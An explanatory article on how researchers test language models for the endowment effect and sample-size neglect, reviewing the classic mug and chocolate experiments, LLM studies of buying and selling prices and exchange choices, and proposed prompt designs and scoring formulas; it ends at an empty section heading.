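# Testing language models for the endowment effect and neglect of sample size

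## The two errors in people, and how a language model is asked about them

Psychologists and economists have studied the endowment effect and sample-size neglect in human judgment since the 1970s. The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. It appears as a gap between the lowest price at which an owner would sell, called willingness to accept (WTA), and the highest price a non-owner would pay for the same thing, called willingness to pay (WTP). Sample-size neglect is the tendency to judge a sample result without considering the size of the sample, so that seven heads in ten coin tosses and seventy in a hundred seem to be equally strong evidence of a biased coin.

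Researchers now test for both errors in language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Researchers first found sample-size neglect with short written problems, and the endowment effect experiments, which used real goods, are easy to retell as written problems. Scoring a model's answers is harder because it requires deciding what the right answer is, and economists still disagree about what the endowment effect in people means.

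### The mug markets

The economist Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran a series of small markets in university classrooms.

The first experiment took place in a law and economics class of 44 students at Cornell University. The students began by trading tokens. The experimenters told each student how much cash he or she would get for a token at the end, an amount that varied between students. Each student then marked on a list of prices whether he or she would trade at each one. In three rounds, 12, 11 and 10 tokens changed hands, close to the 11 that economic theory predicted for each round.

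Then every second student received a Cornell coffee mug, which cost $6 in the campus bookstore, and everyone examined one. On the same forms as before, owners marked the prices at which they would sell and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. There were four rounds, and the trades from one of them, drawn at random afterwards, were carried out. Because chance had decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 owners should have valued theirs less than the typical student did, and about 11 mugs should have been sold in each round. Only 4, 1, 2 and 2 were. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that, so the gap did not narrow with practice.

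The prices of about $7 and $3 often given for this experiment come from a later one in the same paper, which had 77 students at Simon Fraser University in three groups. Sellers had a mug and stated a median price of $7.12 for it, while buyers, who had none, offered a median of $2.87. The third group, the choosers, also had no mug and picked between a mug and money at each price on a list. Their median was $3.12. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or the cash, but the sellers already had the mug and valued it at more than twice as much.

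A ratio of about two is low for this literature. Horowitz and McConnell, in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices across a wide range of goods.

### Why the two prices should nearly agree

In standard economic theory a person has a stable ranking of combinations of money and goods, and ownership plays no part in it. Let *u* stand for how highly someone with wealth *w* ranks a combination. The two prices then follow from two equations:

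- u(w − WTP, mug) = u(w, no mug)
- u(w + WTA, no mug) = u(w, mug)

The most a buyer will pay for a mug is the amount that cancels the gain of having it, and the least a seller will accept is the amount that cancels the loss. The only other difference is that the seller starts out richer by one mug, which hardly matters for a cheap good. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, as is commonly assumed, and owning the mug adds a fixed amount to it. Someone with $10,000 who would pay $3.00 for the mug would then sell it for $3.0009. This difference in wealth can make the two prices differ greatly when the good is a house, but it cannot explain a gap of four dollars for a mug. The choosers also rule out this explanation, because they were exactly as well off as the sellers.

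A habit of bargaining is a more serious possible explanation. People who haggle learn to ask for more than they would take and offer less than they would give, and they may do the same on a questionnaire, where it gains them nothing. Kahneman and colleagues gave two answers to this. First, the same students showed no such habit when they traded tokens using the same forms. Second, in another experiment, with 59 students, a random draw set the price, so no answer could influence it. Under this rule, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, sellers do best to state their true price, because overstating it can only lose them sales they would have welcomed. The gap remained, at $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

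That leaves doubt about what the item is worth. In a discussion thread titled *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, one commenter imagines owning a trading card that might be worth $5. An offer to buy it for $5 suggests it is worth more, and a stranger's offer to sell one for $5 suggests it is worth less, so asking $6 and offering $4 is just caution. But when Kahneman and colleagues repeated the three-group experiment with the price tags left on the mugs, sellers still wanted $7.00 while buyers offered $2.00.

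Shop prices also affect how much owners ask for. Simmons (2015), in *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect*, favours a theory by Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick in which people mainly want to avoid a bad deal. An owner who knows that the shop charges $6 for a mug will refuse $4 for hers, even if she has no attachment to it and values it at only $3. This explanation complicates tests of language models, because their training text is full of prices. A model may give an estimate of what mugs cost, whichever question it is asked.

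### The dispute over the cause

The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. In a simple version of the theory, if a mug is worth *G* dollars as a gain and losses count λ times as much as gains, a chooser should name *G*, a seller λ*G* and a buyer *G*/λ. (The buyer's figure is lower because the money handed over counts as a loss.) The Simon Fraser medians fit this prediction for sellers, who asked 2.3 times what choosers did, but not for buyers, since choosers named only 1.1 times what buyers did. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler accept that people do not feel money spent on an ordinary purchase as a loss, and that the gap comes from reluctance to sell.

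Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler doubted that the gap reveals anything about preferences. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), they combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately: anonymity, a pricing rule that rewards honesty, long instruction in how that rule works, and paid practice. They found no gap for mugs with these precautions in place, but found it again when they used the 1990 procedure. They concluded that the gap arises because people misunderstand the task.

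Others have tried to repeat this, with mixed results. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) also found no gap for mugs under the new procedure, but they found a persistent one for lottery tickets. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, a reply written before that comment reached print, Plott and Zeiler (2010) confirmed that their own lottery data had contained gaps. They considered those data contaminated because the lotteries served as practice rounds, with no training beforehand. In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) could not eliminate the mug gap, even among participants who never made a dominated choice during practice, meaning a choice that is worse than another whatever happens.

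A commenter in the thread on *Is the Endowment Effect Real?* raises a simpler objection to the 2005 design, which is that the buyers also got mugs to hold, so they may have felt like owners too. Together, these results make it hard to believe that misunderstanding is the whole cause. They do show that seemingly minor changes in procedure can remove the effect or bring it back.

The largest test of loss aversion itself came from Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*. They surveyed 4,000 US adults, with real payment, and had each person both sell and buy lottery tickets. A typical ticket gave a 50 percent chance of about $10 and otherwise nothing. On average, people asked 90 percent of a ticket's expected value (the average payout over many draws) when selling and offered 68 percent when buying. The survey also measured loss aversion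 for risky prospects in three ways, for instance by finding the largest loss a person would risk in an even bet against a fixed gain. If loss aversion causes the gap between selling and buying prices, people with more of it should show a bigger gap, but two of the three measures had almost no relation to the ratio of selling to buying price, and the third had a negative one.

Chapman and colleagues used lottery tickets so that both quantities would be in money, so one could still argue that mugs are different. They cite a German study by Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann that found a positive link for a physical object. An earlier study of Brown University students found one for lotteries, and there is weak evidence of one among the highest scorers on the survey's intelligence test. Chapman and colleagues prefer explanations such as caution, where a person who can only estimate a thing's value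 as a range refuses to sell for less than the top of the range or pay more than the bottom.

The endowment effect holds on average, but individuals in the survey varied widely, which matters when judging whether a model's answers are human-like. Only 58 percent of people asked more as sellers than they offered as buyers. Another 12 percent gave equal prices, and 30 percent asked less as sellers, although that last share falls to 15 percent if the rounding in the price lists is treated differently. A person's selling price also barely predicted their buying price.

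### Small samples and coin tosses

Sample-size neglect has no comparable dispute over the right answer, because the right answer is a piece of arithmetic.

The chance of getting at least seven heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 176 in 1,024, or about 17 percent. The chance of getting at least seventy heads in a hundred tosses is about 1 in 25,000. The share of heads is 70 percent in both cases, but a couple of extra heads are enough to reach it in ten tosses, while in a hundred tosses the chance variations mostly cancel out.

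The general rule takes three steps. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. A single toss of a fair coin then has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1/4. Variances of independent tosses add up, so the number of heads in *n* tosses has a variance of n/4. Dividing the number of heads by *n* to get a proportion divides the variance by n², which leaves 1/(4n). The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of that:

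spread of the proportion = 1 / (2√n)

This is about 16 percentage points for 10 tosses, 5 for 100 tosses, and 1.6 for 1,000 tosses. Quadrupling the number of tosses halves the spread. For an event with some other probability *p*, the formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), which also halves when *n* quadruples.

People tend to notice a proportion and overlook the sample size behind it. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, describe this as giving too much weight to the strength of evidence and too little to its amount. Their example has two rules for predicting whether a film gets a good rating. One is right 80 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, but the first is based on about ten times as much data. If the 80 percent comes from 100 films, the 90 percent comes from about nine, and with nine films a difference of ten points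 can easily be luck. The second rule still looks better to most people. Training in statistics does not reliably prevent this error, and Kliegr and colleagues cite research that found it in psychologists who knew statistics. Giving counts ("80 out of 100") instead of percentages reduces mistakes of this general kind. The usual test question is the hospital problem, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital has more days when over 60 percent of the babies born are boys.

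### Questions of preference and questions of belief

A belief question is about what is likely, such as whether ten coin tosses or a hundred are more likely to come out at 70 percent heads. The correct answer can be calculated, so a single wrong answer is enough to show that a person or a model has made a mistake.

A preference question is about what the answerer wants, so no calculation can show that a single answer is wrong. A student who won't sell a mug for less than $7 may simply like it, and one who offers only $3 may already have enough mugs. The only possible error is an inconsistency between answers, as when the same person values the same mug at $7 if they own it and $3 if they don't. A test of the endowment effect therefore needs at least two questions that differ only in ownership, and it measures the difference between the answers.

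In the 1990 markets, sellers and buyers were different people, so no single student was, strictly speaking, inconsistent. The inconsistency was between two groups that were alike because the mugs had been handed out at random. A tester can ask one language model both questions, in separate conversations so that one answer cannot influence the other. This removes the problem of comparing different people, but a gap between the answers could still have reasons other than error.

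Researchers usually need a keyed answer, the one they score as correct or rational. For the endowment effect this is normally "no difference between the prices", which is a weaker standard than the coin-toss calculation. Kahneman and colleagues denied that the gap is generally a mistake. They thought it reflects what people really prefer, given where they start, and that the error is in the economic theory that leaves out the starting point. Someone who accepts this can still ask whether a model reproduces the human pattern, but has little reason to call the pattern irrational.

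Some test items fall between the two kinds of question. A token that the experimenter will redeem for $5 is worth $5, and a seller who holds out for $8 has misunderstood. Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur (2016) write in *Who's biased?* that a lottery ticket has a "clearly defined normative value", so researchers can compare how far buyers and sellers stray from it. Even then, a cautious person may reasonably accept less than the expected value to avoid the risk. Items like these are useful as controls. If a model's buying and selling prices differ even for the $5 token, the difference comes from trouble with the task, not from attachment to property.

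### Putting the questions to a language model

The prompt, which is the text a tester gives the model, can be very short for the endowment effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of judgment and choice in reasoning models, asks in one version for the minimum price the model would accept to sell a ceramic mug and in the other for the maximum it would pay to buy it. The model must answer with a single dollar figure. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses the same pair of questions but has the model choose from an 11-point percentage scale. The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. The answer is therefore a sample, and the same prompt can yield $5 on one run and $8 on the next. A setting called temperature controls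 how random the draw is. If a model gives "5" a probability of 60 percent and "8" the other 40, temperature 1 keeps those probabilities, temperature 0.5 changes them to about 69 and 31 percent, and temperature 0 picks "5" practically every time. A hundred answers at temperature 1 show the spread of one model's output on one prompt, so treating them as the answers of a hundred different people is a sampling error.

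Further training and thinking modes also shape a model's answer. A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt in whatever way seems likely, which may mean adding more questions. Developers turn it into a chat assistant with further training, much of it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. This teaches the model to reply helpfully and sensibly, but it may also move its prices towards what raters find reasonable. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Later tokens depend on that reasoning, so a model can work through the square root of *n* before it answers the coin-toss question. The mug question involves no comparable calculation, and the model may well reason its way to a fair retail price.

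People in the original experiment physically received the object, whereas all such prompts only tell the language model that it owns a mug. In informal pilot runs, Kahneman and colleagues had the impression that the effect was more consistent when people physically received the object, and weaker when they only had a chance of getting it or a right to collect it later.

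## Testing the endowment effect with a choice between goods

In an exchange test, the tester gives each participant one of two goods, offers to swap it for the other, and counts how many people keep what they have. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* lists this as one of the two main ways to measure the endowment effect, along with the valuation test, which uses buying and selling prices. The exchange test has a clear advantage for language models because it needs no prices, so a model can't answer it by estimating what a mug costs in a shop.

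### Mugs and chocolate bars

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports the standard version of this test, run with three groups of students at the University of Victoria. Everyone in a class of 76 received a coffee mug and filled in a short questionnaire while they had the mug. The experimenter then showed them a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to swap. Anyone who wanted to trade held up a coloured paper marked "trade", and one of four experimenters made the exchange on the spot. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. The remaining 55 started with nothing and chose between the two. The mugs sold for $4.95 in the university bookstore and the chocolate for around $6 in local shops.

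| Starting point | Students | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Free choice | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If ownership made no difference, about 56 percent of each group should have gone home with a mug. Instead, the share was 79 percentage points higher among students who started with a mug than among those who started with chocolate. Differences in taste between the classes could explain a few points of that gap, but hardly most of it.

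Loss aversion is one simple explanation for the 79 points. Suppose a student values the mug at *M* and the chocolate at *C* as gains, and λ is again the extra weight of a loss. A mug owner then swaps only if *C* is greater than λ*M*, and a chocolate owner only if *M* is greater than λ*C*. If λ is 2, students whose two values are within a factor of two of each other will keep whichever good they have. On this reading, about 79 percent of the students had values that close together.

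Several of the usual objections to price experiments don't apply here. The students had no price to bargain over, and they all chose between the same two outcomes, so differences in wealth can't matter. They were also less likely to misunderstand the task, since they only had to hold up a piece of paper.

Knetsch also tried a version in which one of the goods was money. He gave 41 students two small chocolate bars and asked for the fewest dollars they would take for them, and gave 39 others two dollars and asked for the fewest bars they would take instead. A random draw set the terms of trade, so students did best by answering honestly. Knetsch first checked that they understood this, and stopped the experiment in four groups where more than a quarter got a practice question wrong. Students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, compared with about $0.90 for those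 who started with money.

### The coin collector

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, a question about keeping and giving up goods. They first considered reusing prompts from the original experiments on people, but many of those involved money, and ChatGPT tended not to give definite answers about money, even in hypothetical cases. They attributed this to its developers' instructions, training on human feedback, or both. Instead, they wrote a story without prices.

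In the story, a coin collector found an extremely rare coin from the 1700s two years ago. Only one other exists, and the collector has just found that one too. The local museum suggests that the collector donate one of them, and the collector, "being ethical and civic-minded", agrees. The coins are identical. ChatGPT had to take the collector's perspective and say in one sentence which coin it would donate, the original from two years ago or the one found today.

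Suri and colleagues ran this in 40 new chats, swapping the order of the two options across runs. ChatGPT kept the older coin in 37. They also gave the story to 40 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Thirty-four of them kept the older coin. With samples this small, a difference of three could easily have arisen by chance.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify its choice in 20 of the runs. Its most common reason, given 13 times, was that the original coin had sentimental value. People gave similar reasons, with 22 of the 40 mentioning attachment, nostalgia or a sense of connection. In the three runs where ChatGPT kept the newer coin, it argued that the original belonged in a museum because it was historically significant as the first one discovered. In three other runs, it cited the same historical significance as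 its reason for keeping the original.

### What the coin question measures

Suri and colleagues summarise the result as valuing "an owned item more than a newly found item", but the collector owns both coins when choosing between them. The coins differ only in how long the collector has owned them, and Suri and colleagues do later describe the finding as a preference related to length of ownership.

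People do show such a preference. *The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects* (Strahilevitz and Loewenstein, 1998) found that people value a thing they own more highly the longer they have owned it. But it distinguishes this from the ordinary endowment effect, which earlier work had found starts as soon as someone gets the object. The ordinary effect should therefore apply to both coins and gives no reason to prefer either. Loss aversion doesn't give one either, since the collector loses one of two coins whichever goes to the museum. The endowment effect could still favour the coin owned longer if a coin found today doesn't yet feel like the collector's own. That may be true of people, but the story has no variant that would test it.

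Using identical coins also makes the size of the result hard to interpret. A collector who didn't care which coin to give away would still need to break the tie, and a rule such as "give away the newest" would produce the same answer every time. So a result of 37 out of 40 could come from strong attachment or from a preference worth less than a cent.

The story also makes sentiment an obvious reason to give, because it includes a two-year history, a stroke of good fortune and the phrase "the original one". Keeping the original coin for that reason is not a mistake. The coins may look alike, but only that one has two years of memories attached.

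Finally, the answer is about a character. A model trained on many stories about collectors may complete this one in the most likely way, and its answer would then be weak evidence of how it would treat goods assigned to it directly. The participants read the same story, so the close match between 37 and 34 may only mean that ChatGPT and the participants describe collectors similarly.

GPT-3.5 gave a human-like answer to the coin question, but this is weak evidence of an endowment effect because the model never had a good that it could swap for another.

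### Exchange tests from 2025 and 2026

No full exchange test of a language model, with both starting goods and a free choice for comparison, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) came closest with a demonstration in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They built chatbots that play members of small-scale societies, using cultural profiles assembled from web searches. One played a member of the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay.

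They based their design on a field experiment by Coren Apicella and colleagues with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. In one version, the experimenter laid a lighter and a packet of cookies on the ground, told the participant which one they now owned, and asked whether they wanted to trade. The participant received an object only after deciding, so swapping took no more effort than keeping. A written prompt can reproduce this setup quite closely.

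The Aché bot saw a picture of two foods, palm pith and guava, and said it would prefer the palm pith. The experimenter gave it the guava and then offered to switch. The bot declined, saying it was happy with the guava. This might be an endowment effect, since the bot turned down the food it had just said it preferred. But this was a single conversation, and there was no second version in which the bot started with palm pith. The bot also kept giving thanks for the gift and talking about sharing, so politeness explains the refusal at least as well. González Bonorino and colleagues repeated their other experiments 100 times for each bot, and they present this one only as an example of what the method can do.

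Other recent work resembles this test more in vocabulary than in design. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) studies fairness by letting models swap bundles of goods with other participants. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests an "endowment" wording in auctions, where the endowment is a sum of money from which the model pays. Models already tended to bid too low, and this wording made them bid lower still.

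### Building a sounder set of prompts

A better test can follow Knetsch closely. It needs three prompts, which might read:

- **Mug owner:** "A random draw has given you a new white coffee mug. It is yours. You can exchange it now, at no cost, for a new 400-gram bar of milk chocolate. Which of the two do you want to have? Answer 'mug' or 'chocolate'."
- **Chocolate owner:** the same text with the two goods switched.
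- **Free choice:** "You can have a new white coffee mug or a new 400-gram bar of milk chocolate. Which of the two do you want to have? Answer 'mug' or 'chocolate'."

Both owner prompts are necessary because a model that keeps the mug in 70 percent of runs may just favour mugs. Each run should be a fresh conversation, and the tester should shuffle the order of the prompts so that a change to the model halfway through doesn't affect one prompt more than the others. Without the random draw described in the prompts, a model could take the assigned good as a recommendation, or as a present that it would be rude to return.

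The tester should also assign the good without first asking which one the model wants. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick with an earlier answer when that answer is shown to it as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the tendency vanished, and the model changed its mind 33 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when it was shown no earlier answer. A model that picks the mug and then declines to swap it may therefore be sticking with its earlier answer, regardless of ownership.

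The free-choice prompt shows which good the model favours when it owns neither. The tester can't assume the choices will split evenly, even with neutral wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products, and they leaned towards the premium one under neutral wording.

Using goods of similar value matters because a strong preference for one can hide the effect of ownership. If owning the mug multiplies the odds of choosing it by 2.7, a model that would otherwise pick the mug 50 percent of the time will pick it 73 percent of the time. A model that would otherwise pick it 95 percent of the time will pick it 98 percent of the time, and a tester could easily miss that change. Sun and colleagues found that other changes in context also moved models most when their baseline choice was uncertain.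 To find suitable goods, a tester can run the free-choice prompt on many pairs and keep those where the model picks each good 40 to 60 percent of the time. Some models may give the same answer to a given pair nearly every time, in which case it is better to use many different pairs and run each a few times.

The wording should contain no history, no giver with feelings and no hint that one good is special, because small cues can have large effects. When Sun and colleagues described a purchase as a well-earned treat rather than an ordinary, practical one, the models chose the premium product about three and a half times as often. The prompt should also rule out trading costs, so it says that the exchange is immediate and free. Both goods are new and have equally detailed descriptions, so that neither is the safer choice.

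Asking the model to name a good, rather than to answer "keep" or "swap", prevents a preference for the word "keep" from looking like an endowment effect. Some models may object that they can't own a mug. The tester can then ask for the answer a person would give, as long as all three prompts do so, but the results will show what the model expects people to choose.

### Calculating the effect

Suppose we run each owner prompt 100 times, and 70 mug owners keep the mug while 55 chocolate owners keep the chocolate. The other 45 chocolate owners swap it for the mug. Owning the mug instead of the chocolate therefore raises the share who end up with the mug from 45 to 70 percent. That is an effect of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

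There is a shortcut. If ownership has no effect and a share *p* of runs favours the mug, then *p* of the mug owners keep it and 1 − *p* of the chocolate owners keep theirs, so the two keeping rates add up to 100 percent. Anything above that is the effect:

effect = share keeping the mug + share keeping the chocolate − 100

Here the result is 70 + 55 − 100 = 25, and for Knetsch's students it is 89 + 90 − 100 = 79. A negative result would mean that owning a good made the model less likely to choose it.

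### Attachment or a preference for leaving things alone

A positive effect could come from a general tendency to stay with the status quo rather than from ownership. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that this tendency is enough to explain the endowment effect in people. One of Gal's examples is a swap between two quarters, one minted in Denver and the other in Philadelphia. Someone who declines the swap can hardly be avoiding a loss, because the coins are worth the same.

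In an exchange test, this tendency can produce the same numbers as attachment. The invented results could also arise if 25 runs in every 100 left things as they were, whatever the goods, and the other 75 followed a plain preference, choosing the mug 60 percent of the time. Among mug owners, 25 + 45 = 70 would keep the mug. Among chocolate owners, 25 + 30 = 55 would keep the chocolate. A 60 to 40 split on the free-choice prompt would fit both explanations too.

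Separating the effect of ownership from a preference for leaving things alone requires another pair of prompts, with a default but no ownership. For example, the model could receive an order form on which someone has already ticked the mug, and could leave the tick or move it to the chocolate. In the other version, the chocolate is already ticked. If the starting tick also shifts choices by about 25 points, a preference for leaving things alone is enough to explain the original result. If the starting tick makes no difference, ownership is the better explanation.

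A model that leaves things alone may prefer the current state, or it may prefer not to act. *CogBias* (2026), a study of several biases in language models, calls the first preference status quo bias and distinguishes it from omission bias, which is judging harm caused by inaction less harshly than the same harm caused by an action. A related preference for not acting could also raise the keeping rates, because keeping the mug in an ordinary exchange test requires no action. A tester can make keeping it require an action by telling the model that the exchange will go ahead unless it objects. A model that prefers the current state should then object and keep its original good, while one that prefers not to act should let the exchange happen.

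## Testing the endowment effect with buying and selling prices

A valuation test compares a selling price (WTA) with a buying price (WTP) for the same good. Unlike an exchange test, it needs no second good of similar value, and its result is an amount of money. But a stated price depends heavily on how the model interprets the question, and the selling and buying questions can't be worded identically. The main tests of this kind have found little sign that language models share the human tendency to set selling prices above buying prices, and in one test the buying prices were higher.

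### Choices to make before writing the prompts

The tester first has to decide who owns the good. The simplest prompt makes the model the owner. The prompt can also make the user the owner and have the model name a price for them, which is closer to how people use assistants. But a good assistant should ask a high price when it sells for someone and offer a low one when it buys for them, so it could produce a human-like gap between selling and buying prices without any attachment to the good. The owner can also be a character, such as a manager who sells a company's equipment. Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold for resale, so a business story may remove the effect even in people.

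A model's price can change a lot depending on who speaks in the prompt. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models whether to accept money in return for an inconvenience, such as waiting 60 minutes for an appointment. In the standard prompt, the model decided for a user. In another version, the user described the situation in the first person and asked for help. With this change, GPT-4o's price for the wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. A selling prompt in one voice therefore can't be usefully compared with a buying prompt in the other.

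The answer format also affects the test. An open question lets the model name any amount, but the easiest amount to name is a shop price. Answers on a fixed scale are easy to score, but if the scale stops at 100 percent of market value, it can't record an owner's asking price above that, which is the kind of answer the test is looking for.

In a third format, the model answers yes or no at each of many prices, much like people filling in the forms in the 1990 mug markets. Cedro and colleagues used 100 amounts between €0.10 and €1,000, each about 10 percent larger than the one before. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers and took the amount the model would accept half the time as its price. This works well if the model rejects every amount up to some point and accepts every amount above it, as the models usually did. But some models tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while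 accepting nearby amounts. Most models also turned down or undervalued money offered for no inconvenience in at least one scenario, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often answered that such an offer was suspicious.

The selling and buying questions should normally go in separate conversations, because a model that sees both may repeat its first price to be consistent, or recognise the pair from a textbook. Asking both together is a different test, which can show whether the model recognises that the prices ought to agree.

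The hardest problem is that a model may treat "the lowest price you would accept" as a request for an opening offer. This kind of haggling, which Kahneman and colleagues had to rule out in people, looks just like an endowment effect. One remedy is to describe the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure in the prompt. It sets the price by a random draw, so a seller gains nothing by overstating the lowest price they would accept.

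The model may not follow this reasoning. *Engineering Simplicity* tested models from four families in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, but the models bid too little, by an average of 2.67. A prompt that compared selling and buying prices cut this shortfall to 2.17, but not consistently. So it makes sense to try the random-price rule first on the $5 token, which the model should price at $5 as both buyer and seller.

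### A thousand pairs of business decisions

The largest valuation test is part of *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, in which Simon Malberg and colleagues measured 30 biases in 20 models. They generated 200 business situations, each with a manager, an industry and a decision. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in a fixed template with details to suit each situation. Five test cases per situation gave 1,000 pairs of prompts for the endowment effect.

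In one prompt of each pair, the model owns an asset and states the least it would accept to give it up. In the other, it doesn't own the asset and states the most it would pay to get it. The researchers sent the two prompts in separate calls at temperature 0. The model could reason freely before choosing one of 11 options, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. A second call to the same model extracted the chosen option from the written answer. The researchers reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests because models often favour options in certain positions.

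Each pair gets a score:

score = (WTA − WTP) / the larger of the two

If the model would sell at 60 and buy at 40, the score is 20/60, or 0.33. If it would sell at 40 and buy at 60, the score is −0.33. Equal prices score zero, and scores range from −1 to 1. When the selling price is *r* times the buying price and *r* is at least 1, the score is 1 − 1/*r*, so a selling price twice the buying price scores 0.5. The median prices of $7.12 and $2.87 from the mug experiment at Simon Fraser University would score 0.60.

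Because the score is a proportion, a ten-point gap between the selling and buying prices affects it more when the prices are low. Selling at 20 and buying at 10 scores 0.5, but selling at 100 and buying at 90 scores only 0.1. The average score can therefore show an effect even when the average selling and buying prices are equal. Suppose a model would sell one asset at 20 and buy it at 10, and would sell another at 80 and buy it at 90. Its average selling and buying prices are both 50, but its average score is 0.19. If both prices for an asset are zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so anyone using it needs a rule for that case.

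The average scores for the endowment effect were:

| Range | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.16 | Phi-3.5 (0.16), WizardLM-2 8x22B (0.14), Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.11), GPT-4o (0.06), Llama 3.1 8B (0.04), Yi-Large (0.03) |
| −0.06 to 0.00 | Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.2 1B (both 0.00), GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 2 9B (both −0.01), Claude 3 Haiku (−0.05), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma 2 27B (both −0.06) |
| −0.29 to −0.13 | Mistral Small (−0.13), Mistral Large (−0.16), Qwen2.5 72B (−0.17), Llama 3.1 70B (−0.21), WizardLM-2 7B (−0.22), GPT-4o mini (−0.25), Llama 3.2 3B (−0.29) |

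The average over the 20 models was −0.05, compared with −0.01 for a program that picked options at random. No model came close to 0.5. Fourteen of the 20 had negative scores, counting two that round to zero. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of zero, 14 or more would be negative about 6 percent of the time. That calculation also assumes the models are independent, which isn't true of models that share a developer and much of their training text. So these results aren't good evidence of a general tendency in either direction.

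With 1,000 pairs, chance should move a model's average score by a few hundredths at most. The scores for GPT-4o mini and Phi-3.5 are larger than that, so both models probably respond differently to these prompts. The zero for Llama 3.2 1B is less informative because that model failed to choose an option in a third of all the bias tests.

I would not read the average as showing that the models lack an endowment effect.

 

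The average score can be near zero even when individual pairs show large gaps, because positive and negative scores cancel. The business setting may weaken the effect, and the scale's upper limit may hide it. All 1,000 pairs also come from a single template, so different wording might have produced a different average.

### Mugs, notebooks and a reversed gap

In *Sparks of Rationality*, published in January 2026, Ala Tak and colleagues asked models for open-ended prices for everyday goods. The items included a ceramic mug, a spiral notebook, a ballpoint pen, a USB drive, a travel umbrella, a raffle ticket and an insulated lunch bag. Each prompt gave the item's name and a neutral description, such as "11 oz plain white ceramic coffee mug, new, no logo". The researchers told the model that it had just received the item before asking for a minimum selling price, and that it did not own the item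 before asking for a maximum buying price.

The researchers tested open models, most of them small: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B. At the neutral baseline, every model's average selling price was lower than its average buying price. For the smaller Qwen3, the averages over all items were $5.17 for selling and $7.89 for buying. Malberg and colleagues' formula gives a score of −0.34 for these averages, lower than the score of any of the 20 models in the earlier study. This model's average selling price remained below its average buying price when the researchers steered it towards sadness or disgust.

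Tak and colleagues suspected that the model might treat a sale as a sign that the owner wants to get rid of the item, so they tried two more selling prompts on the smaller Qwen3. In the "unload" scenario, the model had bought the item but now wanted to get rid of it. In the "gift-buyer" scenario, the item was an unexpected gift and someone else had asked to buy it.

| Prompt | Average price |
|---|---|
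| Buying | $7.89 |
| Selling, original wording | $5.17 |
| Selling, gift-buyer wording | $4.13 |
| Selling, unload wording | $3.84 |

The unload wording lowered the price, as expected. But if the same idea had been keeping the price low in the original prompt, the gift-buyer prompt should have raised it by adding a gift and an eager buyer. Instead, the price fell by about a dollar. Tak and colleagues conclude that the unload reading can't fully explain the reversed gap. Given these prices, it may explain none of it, although the gift-buyer prompt changed two things at once. Mentioning a particular buyer may have made the model more accommodating, for instance.

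The averages are in dollars, so expensive items count for more than cheap ones, and a model that answers in whole dollars can hardly express a small gap for a ballpoint pen. Neither problem is likely to reverse the sign of the gap in every model, but a difference in how the models respond to the words "minimum" and "maximum" could, as could some habit that they share.

### Fairness, generosity or the ends of a price range

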